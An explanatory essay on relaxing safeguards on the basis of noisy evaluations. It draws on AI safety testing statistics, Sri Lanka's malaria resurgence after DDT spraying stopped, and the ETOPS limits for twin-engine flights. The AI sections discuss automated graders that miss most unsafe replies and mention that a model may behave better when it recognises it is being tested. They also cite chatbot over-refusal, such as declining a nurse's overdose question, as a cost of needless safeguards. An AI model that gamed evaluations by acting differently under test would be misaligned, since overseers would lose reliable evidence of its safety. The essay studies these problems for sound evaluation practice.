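# Relaxing Safety Measures on the Strength of Noisy Evaluations

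## What an evaluation can show before a safeguard is relaxed

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of a harm, such as a vaccine, a content filter, or a person who watches a machine and can stop it. Safeguards are usually a burden for as long as they stay in force, so the people who run them keep asking whether they still need them. They tend to answer with an evaluation, meaning a test, trial or surveillance system whose result they use to judge how large a risk is. If the result looks good, someone has to decide whether to keep, loosen or remove the safeguard. Relaxation means either loosening or removing it.

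Health ministries must decide whether to relax a safeguard when cases of a disease fall, aviation regulators when engines become more reliable, and AI companies when a model does well on its safety tests. The evidence is often thin, and the safeguard itself may be why the results look good. Statisticians worked out most of the relevant reasoning long before AI safety tests existed, and it requires little more than school algebra.

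### The two errors and what they cost

An evaluation can miss an unacceptable danger (a false negative), leading the decision-maker to relax a safeguard that people needed. It can also indicate an unacceptable danger that does not exist (a false alarm), which keeps a needless safeguard in place. Even without a false alarm, a needless safeguard can remain because the test was inconclusive and nobody wanted to act on the result.

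*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for certifying AI models that takes these errors into account. It starts from the presumption that a model fails more often than a set tolerance allows, and certifies the model only if the data provide strong evidence against that. The procedure caps the chance of certifying an unsafe model (at 5% in the paper's illustrations), and the team then calculates the chance of withholding a safe and useful one. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to relax the safeguard. That is often sensible, but withholding a safe model means losing its benefits, and a fixed 5% cap takes no account of how large that loss is.

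If a safeguard is relaxed wrongly, people get hurt, sometimes many at once and sometimes irreversibly. The harm from keeping an unneeded safeguard is harder to see because it builds up gradually and the people affected rarely know about it. Patients may go without care at a clinic that ran short because the ministry paid for another round of spraying, or a chatbot may decline to answer a nurse's question about overdoses. These losses can add up to more than the harm the safeguard prevents, so keeping it "just in case" is also a risk, and can be the wrong choice. An unneeded safeguard also uses up attention and goodwill that other safeguards depend on, and it keeps everyone from finding out what the risk would be without it.

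### Where a clean result can mislead

Suppose a company runs 1,000 test conversations with a chatbot and records no harmful reply. The chatbot may well be safe, but one that gives a harmful reply in an average of one in 1,000 conversations would still produce this result about 37% of the time. This is sampling error, the chance difference between a measured rate and the true one, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

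Grading error occurs when the chatbot gives harmful replies and the person or program scoring the transcripts passes them, or when harmless replies are scored as harmful. Bias pushes results in one direction and does not shrink as the sample grows. For example, testers who write every prompt in tidy, polite English will probably get better behaviour than the public does, however many conversations they run. A test may also leave out whole situations. If nobody tried conversations in Tamil, or conversations that run for weeks, the result has no direct bearing on them. More trials of the same kind reduce sampling error but not grading error, bias or gaps in coverage, so it is worth finding out which problem one has before paying for a bigger test.

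### The rule of three

Sampling error is the part that arithmetic can settle. Suppose each trial has the same unknown chance p of producing a harm, and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. A single trial comes up clean with probability 1 − p, and all n of them come up clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest harm rate that still fits a clean run tolerably well, set that probability to 5%:

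(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If n independent trials show no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The bound is the harm rate p at which n trials would have a 5% chance of showing no harm, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated it for surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their early series of keyhole operations. They recommend it for more than 30 cases. With 10 cases, the rule gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%. For other levels of confidence, *How Often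 Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the general form ln(1/δ)/n, where δ is the accepted chance of error. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If 1,000 trials produce no harmful outcomes, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than that, a run of 1,000 trials would come back clean less than one time in twenty. This does not mean that the rate is 0.3%, or that it has a 95% chance of being lower. A service that handles a million conversations a day could pass this test and still produce 3,000 harmful ones daily.

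The bound is pessimistic by design, which can cause problems of its own. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the pessimism compounds when several bounds are combined, and comparisons between options can become incoherent. For example, a new operation with no deaths in 50 patients has a bound of 6%, so it looks worse than an old operation with a well-measured death rate of 4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also argues against basing decisions on cautious bounds: "It is better to be candid than conservative". Candour here means stating openly how likely the harm seemed before the data came in, and letting the data revise that estimate.

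### When the grader misses harms

Somebody has to decide whether each reply counts as harmful, and in AI testing the grader is often another AI model. Suppose the grader catches only a share s of the harms that occur. A trial then produces a caught harm with probability s × p, and the rule of three applies to that product, so s × p is at most about 3/n. Dividing by s gives

p ≤ 3/(ns)

If a grader that catches 60% of harms flags none in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/(1,000 × 0.6), or 0.5%. With a perfect grader, it would be 0.3%. The adjustment for missed harms follows from the standard relation between the rate of flags, the true rate of harm and the grader's two error rates, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out.

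This formula still works when the grader raises false alarms, as long as people check every reply it flags. Suppose it flags 80 of the 1,000 replies and reviewers clear all 80. The confirmed count is then zero. Any harm the grader missed is among the 920 replies that nobody read, and dividing by s accounts for that.

Assuming that a grader catches 60% of unsafe replies is, if anything, generous. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran seven automated graders on about 35,000 replies to Chinese prompts that the team had reworded to disguise harmful intent. The graders caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged between 3% and 69% of the safe ones. If a grader that catches only 23% of unsafe replies flags none in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the unsafe reply rate is 1.3%. These figures may not carry over to ordinary traffic, because the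 prompts were deliberately hard and AI models supplied most of the reference labels, while human experts audited samples.

The share also varies with the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that AI graders are poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit content such as violence. A value of s measured on violent content is therefore the wrong one to use in a bound for financial advice.

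If s is close to zero, there is no bound at all. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated gate that checked a food-and-drink ordering agent before release. The gate flagged none of the 100 test conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. The AI grader inside the system had often described such problems in written notes, but the developers had set the gate to react only to crashes and a few hard-coded checks. The study covered only the team's own agent, and the test conversations leaned towards hard cases. But whatever the exact numbers, zero flags from a gate like this are consistent with almost any true rate of defects.

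Where there are too many flags for people to check, evaluators have to correct for false alarms by calculation, and this works less well than one might hope. Feng and colleagues convert the tolerance for true failures into a tolerance for flags:

tolerated flag rate = false-alarm rate + (share caught − false-alarm rate) × tolerated failure rate

A grader might catch 60% of harms and wrongly flag 15% of harmless replies, which is close to one of the settings that Yang and colleagues tested. It would flag 15% of replies from a model with no harms and 15.45% from a model exactly at a 1% tolerance. The decision depends on that gap of 0.45 percentage points. But if the evaluators estimated the false-alarm rate from 1,000 replies that humans had labeled harmless, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, more than twice the gap.

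*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the general point that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak. Over-flagging is not rare. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a grader made 329 errors on model replies, of which 233 were false alarms and 76 were missed harms. Without a correction, relying on a grader like that would make decision-makers more likely to keep safeguards they do not need.

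### Bias, gaps and the safeguard itself

No formula of this kind exists for bias, because its size does not depend on n. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that reuses problems from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it will do with larger ones. The paper reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that at least 27% relied in part on data chosen for convenience. Repeating an evaluation checks only for noise, because a benchmark can return the same score every time and still miss part of what it is supposed to measure (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

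Bias can make an evaluation overstate the danger as well as understate it. Expert attackers who spend a month trying to break a model may record a far higher harm rate than ordinary use ever produces, and a company that takes that rate at face value will keep more protection than it needs. An evaluation can understate the danger if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

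Kaur (2026) states the problem of gaps most starkly in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint on adversarial testing. If a harm occurs only in situations that testers almost never sample but users meet all the time, a test of any length that finds no harm puts no limit on the harm rate in use, unless one adds an assumption that links the test to real life. To check how safe that assumption is, Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Kaur acknowledges that those queries come from ordinary users. Deliberate attackers may write prompts much closer to the tests, but there is no large public collection of their prompts to check this.

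Confounding by the safeguard is a source of error in which the measured risk is low because the safeguard was working during the measurement. For example, parents who put a gate at the top of the stairs and count no falls in a year have learned how often a toddler falls with the gate shut, but not how often the toddler would fall without it. Even ten years of the same data would not help, because the parents would need some observation with the gate open.

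### From a bound to a decision

Whether an upper bound of 0.3% is low enough to justify relaxing the safeguard depends on how bad each kind of error would be and how much reason there was to worry before the evaluation.

A test result's likelihood ratio measures how much the result should change one's mind. It is the probability of the result if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is acceptably safe. If 5% of dangerous systems and 50% of acceptably safe ones would pass a test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of danger after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a pass turns even odds into odds of 1 to 10. A result with a ratio near 1 barely changes the odds, even if it looks impressive.

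The loss ratio, L, is the cost of wrongly relaxing a safeguard divided by the cost of wrongly keeping it. Relaxing has an expected cost of P(danger) × (cost of wrongly relaxing). Keeping has an expected cost of P(safe) × (cost of wrongly keeping). It makes sense to relax when the expected cost of relaxing is no greater than that of keeping, and rearranging that condition gives

P(danger) / P(safe) ≤ 1/L

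Relaxing a safeguard is justified only if the odds of danger after the test are at or below 1/L, where L is how many times as bad a wrong relaxation would be as a needless safeguard. If it would be 100 times as bad, the odds must be no higher than 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. If the two are equally bad, even odds are low enough. If the safeguard is so burdensome that L is below 1, relaxing is the better choice even when danger is somewhat more likely than not. The threshold therefore already accounts for the burden of needless protection, which doesn't have to be raised separately afterwards to justify relaxing.

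The threshold also determines how strong the test evidence must be. The likelihood ratio must be no higher than 1/(L × prior odds). From even odds with L = 100, that is 0.01. Someone who began with a 10% probability of danger needs only 0.09. People who disagree about whether to relax the safeguard can at least identify whether they disagree about L, the prior odds, or the strength of the test evidence.

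### Common harms and rare ones

Kaur applies this to the plainest kind of AI safety test, in which evaluators send a model n prompts and count the harmful replies. The two hypotheses are a harm rate p, which counts as dangerous, and half that rate, which counts as acceptable. Half is the choice because a 50% reduction is what safety reports, according to Kaur, most often claim. A clean run then has the likelihood ratio

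[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Setting this equal to the required value and solving for n gives the length of the clean run needed. The table assumes even prior odds. Its last column shows the effect of a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set.

| Dangerous harm rate p | Clean trials needed, L = 10 | Clean trials needed, L = 100 | Odds of danger after 520 clean trials fall by a factor of |
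|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 915 | 13.7 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 9,204 | 1.3 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 92,097 | 1.03 |

The last column drops steeply because rarer harms are less likely to appear in the test. At a rate of 1%, a dangerous model should produce about five harmful replies in 520 attempts, so seeing none is informative. At 0.01%, a dangerous model produces none 95% of the time and an acceptable one 97% of the time. In reply to critics who call safety benchmarks worthless, Kaur argues that a test with no harmful replies is good evidence about common harms but close to no evidence about rare ones. The largest of the eight test suites in the preprint has 2,100 prompts, which is more than enough for L = 100 at a rate of 1% but far too few at 0.1%.

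The table also shows that disagreements about L affect the number of trials less than disagreements about how rare the harm is. Raising L from 10 to 100 only doubles the number of trials, because n grows with the logarithm of L, while making the harm ten times rarer multiplies the number by ten.

L should not always stay at 100 as the harm rate falls. If each harmful reply is equally bad, a model with a tenth of the harm rate does a tenth of the damage, and L should fall in proportion. Starting from 100 at a rate of 1%, L would be 1 at a rate of 0.01%, and even odds would meet the threshold before any test. So the figure of 92,097 applies to harms that are rare and very severe, and it would be a poor reason to keep a burdensome safeguard against rare, minor ones.

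With these hypotheses, a test that allows no harmful replies would also reject most acceptable models. A model with a harm rate of 0.5%, acceptable by assumption, would get through 915 trials without a harmful reply only about 1% of the time, so a company that required this would hold back about 99 in 100 such models. Allowing some harmful replies is fairer, but it requires a longer test. With 3,000 trials, more than three times as many, the same arithmetic permits up to 15 harmful replies at L = 100, and the acceptable model passes slightly more than half the time. If the harm rates of acceptable models are actually far below half the dangerous rate, those models can easily pass without a harmful reply, and the problem goes away.

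The mathematics is elementary and, as Kaur says, not new. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the central bound in 1983. The bound assumes independent trials, which real test sets rarely provide. Test makers often write a few templates and produce many variants of each, so a model that handles one variant will tend to handle the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so a test that needs 915 independent trials needs roughly 3,100 prompts. Rerunning a test until it shows no failures also violates the independence assumption.

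### Better tests instead of bigger ones

When a plain test would need 92,097 clean trials, a more discriminating test is often better than a larger one. A discriminating test elicits harm much more often from a dangerous model than from an acceptable one. In Kaur's example, a campaign by skilled attackers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9 and lowers the odds of danger ninefold. A plain test for a harm with a 0.1% rate needs about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. Three failed campaigns lower the odds by a factor of 729, well past what L = 100 requires from even odds, and an acceptable model would still pass all three 73% of the time. The more discriminating test therefore reduces both the chance of passing a dangerous model and the chance of failing an acceptable one, which requiring a long run of clean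 trials does not.

How much a failed attack campaign shows depends on how often the attackers break acceptable models as well as dangerous ones. If they break 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence of safety than one failed campaign by attackers who break just as many dangerous models but far fewer acceptable ones. A hundred probes from one expert count as a single trial if each probe is based on the reply to the last.

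All these rates are illustrative, and the real ones are hard to measure. To learn how often a procedure succeeds against a dangerous model, evaluators need a model they know is dangerous. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how their tests performed on them. The rate for acceptable models is even harder to measure. If nobody has tried a campaign on a model known to be dangerous, the campaign may be excellent or useless, and evaluators cannot tell which from the fact that it found nothing.

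Better grading sharpens a test more modestly. Since the bound is 3/(ns), raising the share of harms that the grader catches from 30% to 60% lowers the bound as much as doubling the number of trials. Testers can also narrow what remains untested. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program that must fail no more than once in a billion runs. Showing this by sampling alone would take about three billion clean trials. If formal proof covers all but a thousandth of the cases, testers need to sample only from that thousandth, and three million clean trials are enough. Such proofs suit conventional software, but it is hard to see what would play the same role for a chatbot that accepts any text.

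### How often evaluators report uncertainty

Computing an upper bound takes seconds, and methods exist for the harder cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) supplies a corrected estimate and a confidence interval for results graded by an AI model. Yet in Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks from major conferences between 2018 and 2024, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* rightly cautions that this does not make all the reported differences noise. However, readers cannot tell which ones are. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports confidence intervals for its own scores and notes that leaderboards typically rank models without any.

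Outsiders also lack much of the information they would need to work out the uncertainty. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 published AI results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the settings under which the model ran. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half the cases. These figures cover AI benchmarks in general, most of which nobody uses to justify relaxing a safeguard, so they are indirect evidence of how companies handle the tests that matter most.

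In a preliminary review of safety disclosures in nine documents from AI laboratories, Kaur found only one measure of harm reported with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact number of trials. Even exact counts can omit the share of replies that are harmful, which is the rate users would encounter. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful cases among 328 test prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that led to harm. But the testers had drawn five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful replies among them.

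## Malaria in Sri Lanka: stopping spraying after cases fell

Mosquitoes spread malaria parasites from person to person through their bites. In Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, an epidemic in 1934–35 killed about 80,000 people. The main carrier there, the mosquito *Anopheles culicifacies*, usually rests inside houses after feeding, so an insecticide that stays active on the walls can kill it. Health workers began spraying homes with one such insecticide, DDT, in November 1945. According to *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012), reported cases fell from 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963, and 11 of those 17 patients had caught the disease abroad. The government then stopped most of the spraying, and in 1969 the country reported 538,000 cases.

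### From 17 cases to half a million

Sri Lanka was following the international eradication campaign of the World Health Organization (WHO), which it joined in 1958. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014) traces the campaign to experience in Greece. The planners believed that if transmission stopped completely in an area for a few years, spraying could end there without malaria coming back. They also wanted to move quickly because some Greek mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT. They allowed about five years of spraying, after which a region could stop if tests found no parasites in infants and fewer than 0.5 cases a year per 1,000 people, with 5–10% of the population screened.

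Sri Lanka had good reasons to want to stop spraying. Malaria control had at one time taken up to two thirds of the country's public health budget, according to WHO's *Sri Lanka free of malaria* (2017), and every further year of spraying gave mosquitoes more opportunity to develop resistance. The results also looked excellent. A May 1960 survey of a fifth of the country's infants found no infections.

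Karunaweera and colleagues say spraying stopped in April 1963 except around jungle areas, while other accounts put the halt in 1964. New cases appeared within months, and malaria kept spreading even though teams went back to spray the affected places. The country had 150 cases in 1964. *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases* (Wisden, Hewadikaram and colleagues, 2024) reports 800 between July and September 1967, many of them in new farming settlements and development projects. The infection reached a gem-mining centre and a place of pilgrimage, and spread from there through the malarious regions. A rise from 150 cases to 538,000 in five years is nearly twelve doublings, or one every five months on average.

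Reported cases probably understate the epidemic. *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* (Abeyasinghe, Galappaththy and colleagues, 2012) cites an estimate of 1.5 million cases for 1967 and 1968 together. Wisden and colleagues give a total of 58 deaths. Few people died because nearly all the infections came from *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the less lethal malaria parasites, and free treatment was widely available by then. The worst consequence may have been the return of malaria as a lasting problem, with another 687,599 cases in 1987.

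### Why the case count could not settle the decision

The 17 cases in 1963 came after years of intensive spraying. To decide whether to stop, officials needed to know how malaria would spread without spraying. As a simple model shows, the case count could not help them because it was confounded by the safeguard, the spraying itself.

Epidemiologists describe an infection's ability to spread by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. If R is below 1, each imported case starts a chain that dies out. It causes R local cases on average, which cause R² more, and so on, and the total comes to

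local cases per imported case = R / (1 − R)

In a hypothetical example, two islands each receive 11 imported malaria cases a year. The 11 is a real figure and the others are invented, but together they match Sri Lanka's case total for 1963.

| | Island A | Island B |
|---|---|---|
| R without spraying | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Share of transmission that spraying prevents | 90% | 50% |
| R with spraying | 0.35 | 0.35 |
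| Total cases a year with spraying | 17 | 17 |
| After spraying stops | Each case causes 3.5 more, and an epidemic follows | About 37 cases a year, in small outbreaks that die out |

Island B can stop spraying and accept a few more cases, but island A can stop safely only if it finds and treats infections very quickly. Both islands report 17 cases. That count is equally probable on either island, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not change the odds that stopping is dangerous. Testing every infant instead of a fifth would not change this, because the infants on both islands live in sprayed houses.

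The two islands differ in receptivity, which is how readily malaria spreads if someone reintroduces it. Receptivity depends on things like the climate, the number of mosquitoes and how often they bite people, so a country with no malaria can still be highly receptive. By 2016, Sri Lanka had gone almost four years without a local case, but its mosquito surveys still found that malaria could spread easily in many areas. Cohen and colleagues argue that control programmes usually leave receptivity unchanged, so malaria tends to return to its old level when the programmes end. Economic development or environmental change can lower receptivity, but usually slowly.

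Officials in 1963 had some evidence about the risk of going without spraying. Abeyasinghe and colleagues report that Sri Lanka had cut back spraying in 1954 because cases were falling, and quickly restored it when malaria rose again. By 1963 the country had far fewer parasites, which made a second withdrawal more reasonable. Malaria cannot spread without parasites, even where conditions suit it well. But people would keep bringing the parasite in, so preventing a resurgence without spraying depended on finding their infections before mosquitoes spread them.

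### Less surveillance, later warning

WHO's plan called for intense surveillance after spraying stopped, to find and treat any remaining cases. Sri Lanka's surveillance weakened instead. WHO later listed undetected cases in scattered jungle settlements and poor monitoring of mosquitoes among the causes of the epidemic. *Vivax* parasites are especially hard to find because they can lie dormant in the liver and later cause a relapse. At some point health workers also shortened the drug course that prevents relapses from 14 days to 5. WHO considers this change a likely cause of later peaks.

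When surveillance weakens, the case count can stay flat while the disease spreads. If there are 100 infections and clinics detect 60% of them, they report 60 cases. They would report the same number if infections tripled and the detection rate fell to 20%. Nobody knows how far detection fell in Sri Lanka, but any fall would have made stopping spraying look safer than it was.

WHO dates the 1950s cutback to 1955 rather than 1954, and notes that teams kept monitoring both patients and mosquitoes. They noticed malaria rising, and spraying resumed before a large epidemic developed. *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* (Wijesundere and Ramasamy, 2017) reports that in the 1960s the government had also disbanded many of its spraying teams. Even a prompt warning would therefore have been harder to act on. Two episodes are too few to show how much of the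 difference in outcome was due to surveillance.

Mauritius also reduced spraying after malaria cases fell. Its spraying campaign of 1948–52 cut malaria from 105 cases per 1,000 people to 2.6. The government then limited spraying to places where malaria persisted and set up a mobile squad to look for cases, according to *Preventing the Reintroduction of Malaria in Mauritius*. The island eliminated the disease, but later stopped routine testing and scaled back mosquito control. Malaria returned in 1975 after a natural disaster.

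### Other explanations for the epidemic

DDT resistance probably did not start the epidemic. Wisden and colleagues report that DDT still worked well against the local mosquitoes in tests in 1967 and 1968. The first signs of resistance came in 1969, when the epidemic was already huge. Resistance later made malaria harder to control, and it was a sound reason not to spray indefinitely.

Weather is a more plausible explanation for the epidemic. In a drought, Sri Lanka's rivers shrink into pools where the main malaria mosquito breeds, and the country had 20 epidemics between 1868 and 1948, before spraying brought malaria under control. Abeyasinghe and colleagues name low rainfall as a contributor in the 1960s. It may explain the epidemic's timing and some of its size, so it would be wrong to blame all 538,000 cases on the end of spraying. But Sri Lanka had droughts regularly, so any estimate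 of the risk without spraying should have included them. Even *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño*, a study of the role of climate, links the resurgence to relaxed control.

Much the same is true of migration. Miners, pilgrims and settlers carried the parasite around the country, and the epidemic might have been slower or smaller if fewer of them had travelled. But people had to be able to travel, so a safe plan had to allow for it.

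Officials may also have relaxed control because of funding. In UCSF's *Sri Lanka Celebrates Two Years Without Malaria* (2014), Richard Feachem, who chaired an international group on malaria elimination, says that the country failed to sustain its programme because it had few cases left and other priorities. If the money would have run out anyway, misreading the case count mattered less than it seems. But the two causes are hard to separate, because a low count also makes a malaria budget look easy to cut.

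Karunaweera and colleagues write that the exact reason for the failure is unclear. Few documents survive, and nobody preserved parasites or mosquitoes from the period for later analysis. There is strong evidence that relaxing control contributed to the failure, but nobody can calculate how much.

### What 75 resurgences add

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. In August 2011 they searched medical databases and WHO's libraries for English, French or Spanish reports of malaria resurgence, and checked the reference lists of those reports. They counted an event only if malaria had fallen because of control measures and then risen for more than one year or transmission season. They found 75 such events in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s.

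In the literature, 68 of the 75 events (91%) were attributed at least partly to weakened control programmes. Conditions that favoured transmission, such as migration or weather, were cited for 44 events (59%), and drug or insecticide resistance for 24 (32%). The percentages add up to more than 100 because most events had several suggested causes. Lack of money was the most common reason for a weakened programme. In 17 events, the measures were stopped deliberately, often because a pilot project had ended.

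The 91% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 273 suggested causes in the review, only 45 (16%) came with detailed analysis, and the rest were assertions. Weakened programmes were still the most common cause among those 45, at 60%. The review team also acknowledges that authors' interests and employers may have influenced which causes they named. Staff of a national programme, for example, might be reluctant to blame it. The review also counted only places where control had previously worked, so a lapse in control was always an obvious explanation.

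The figure also doesn't mean that relaxing control leads to a resurgence 91% of the time. The review searched for resurgences, so places that cut back without trouble would not appear. Of 50 listed programmes that had eliminated malaria, mostly during WHO's eradication campaign, the review found later resurgences in only four. That is encouraging for countries that reach zero cases, but it doesn't show how many of the other 46 kept some protection in place.

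### Reaching zero and staying there

Sri Lanka eventually eliminated malaria while reducing spraying. In 1996 it switched from spraying everywhere to spraying high-risk areas, and the number of people covered fell from 728,789 in 2008 to 75,354 in 2012. Meanwhile, it expanded surveillance. Mobile clinics looked for infections in remote places, including in people without symptoms, and from 2008 health workers investigated every case. They found the last indigenous case (a local infection not directly linked to an imported one) in October 2012, and WHO certified the country malaria-free in September 2016.

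After local cases reached zero, the government kept much of this system. Laboratories examined more than 1.14 million blood slides in 2015, when the country had 36 cases, all imported. Teams continued to survey mosquitoes, put larva-eating fish in breeding sites and hand out insecticide-treated nets. They also screened groups such as asylum seekers and soldiers returning from peacekeeping missions. This work is expensive, even though hardly anyone in the country catches malaria. In April 2026, nearly ten years after certification, WHO said that Sri Lanka would need continued investment to stay malaria-free.

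Sri Lanka's recent record does not show that it could safely cut back surveillance and treatment. From 2013 to 2015, the country detected 180 imported cases, and none led to a local infection. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an imported case spreads is about 1.7%. But that bound applies only with surveillance and treatment in place, and it assumes the cases were independent, which they were not, since some patients had travelled together. Most of the patients were also in the Western Province, where the main malaria mosquito hardly breeds. The record is therefore little evidence of what would happen if an infected traveller went untreated in the dry zone. An imported infection did spread in December 2018, when a Sri Lankan in the south-eastern district of Moneragala caught *vivax* malaria from local mosquitoes, according to a 2019 report in *Malaria Journal*.

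### How to test a withdrawal

In the 1960s, officials could have measured the risk with a trial withdrawal, stopping spraying in a few districts, continuing it in similar ones, and testing people more often in both. Events elsewhere suggest that the trial would have been informative. At Garki in Nigeria, the share of people infected fell below 5% during a pilot project and returned to about 50% after it ended. In Uganda, malaria rebounded when a spraying programme stopped and came back under control when spraying resumed, according to *Resurgent and delayed malaria*. A trial can therefore reveal a resurgence while officials can still reverse it, provided they keep the spraying teams.

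A fair trial of stopping spraying needed districts in the dry zone, large enough that arrivals from sprayed areas would not dominate the result. The eradication programme had left the wet and intermediate zones unsprayed because it found no active transmission there, but their apparent safety was a poor guide to the dry zone. The main malaria mosquito is rare in most of the wet zone except during severe droughts, and spraying in the dry zone probably reduced the number of infected people who travelled to the unsprayed areas.

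The trial would also have needed to last more than a year, because a single year of normal rain could have given false reassurance. At Pare-Taveta, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, malaria took up to three years to return to its old level after a spraying pilot ended, and in Sri Lanka about four years passed between when spraying stopped and the outbreaks of 1967. Some people would have caught malaria because of the trial, though far fewer than in a national epidemic, and any district where malaria did not return could have stopped paying for spraying years before the rest.

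A district might also have stayed free of malaria only because no infected person arrived. To judge whether malaria could spread there if someone brought in the parasite, the teams would have needed to count the mosquitoes that bite people, as Sri Lankan teams do now.

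## Twin-engine flights over oceans: a limit relaxed in stages

An airliner with two engines can fly on one, so the main danger after an engine failure is that the second engine will fail before the aircraft reaches a runway. From the 1950s, US rules limited this risk by requiring twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, at the speed they could hold on one engine in still air. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has since let approved airlines fly much further from airports under a scheme called ETOPS, now short for "extended operations".

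Most people in aviation consider ETOPS a success. One reason is that the FAA could measure the danger while the safeguard was still in force, because keeping an aircraft close to an airport doesn't make its engines less likely to fail. In Sri Lanka, by contrast, spraying lowered the malaria count that officials relied on.

### From 60 minutes to 330

Regulators wrote the 60-minute rule for piston engines, which failed far more often than jets. By the 1980s, some twin-engine jets could carry enough fuel and passengers to cross an ocean, but the rule forced airlines to take detours or use aircraft with more engines. According to the aviation site AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever*, the Boeing 767 burned about 7,000 pounds less fuel an hour than the three-engine aircraft it replaced on one route. Without ETOPS, airlines would have burned that extra fuel on every flight.

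The FAA made its first exceptions in 1977, allowing 75 minutes in the Caribbean. Its *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (June 1985) set out how an airline could get approval for 120 minutes. The agency said it would not consider more until experience clearly justified it. It raised the limit to 180 minutes in December 1988, and in 2000 it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) made the scheme a formal regulation and permitted 240 minutes or more in some remote regions. By 2011 the Boeing 777 had approval for 330 minutes.

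The limit was relaxed in stages, and each step depended on results from the one before. Under the 1988 guidance, an aircraft type that had qualified only for 120 minutes needed a year of service at that limit before it could move to 180. An airline normally needed a year at 120 minutes too.

Some of the later steps met resistance. When airlines asked for 207 minutes, the Allied Pilots Association, a union, argued that the real purpose was to help sell the Boeing 777 and that an extension could be economically desirable without being necessary. The FAA reported that 32 of 44 commenters supported the extension. The union may have been right about the motive, but saving money is a legitimate reason to relax a safeguard if the added risk is small enough.

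### Counting engine shutdowns

The main measure in ETOPS is the in-flight shutdown rate, the number of engine shutdowns in the air per 1,000 hours of engine operation. The FAA calculates it over the previous 12 months for each combination of aircraft and engine, using every such aircraft in the world, including those that fly only short routes.

In 1985 the FAA required an acceptable and stable engine shutdown rate. It set no number, but the rate had to be low enough that both engines would fail from independent causes no more than once in 100 million flight hours. The 1988 guidance set limits of about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120-minute approval and 0.02 for 180-minute approval. The 2007 rule requires 0.01 for longer approvals, except the special 207-minute approval. These limits are readiness criteria, which are conditions set in advance for relaxing a safeguard. CustomsMobile,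 a site that reproduces US regulations, still listed the 0.05 and 0.02 limits in September 2026.

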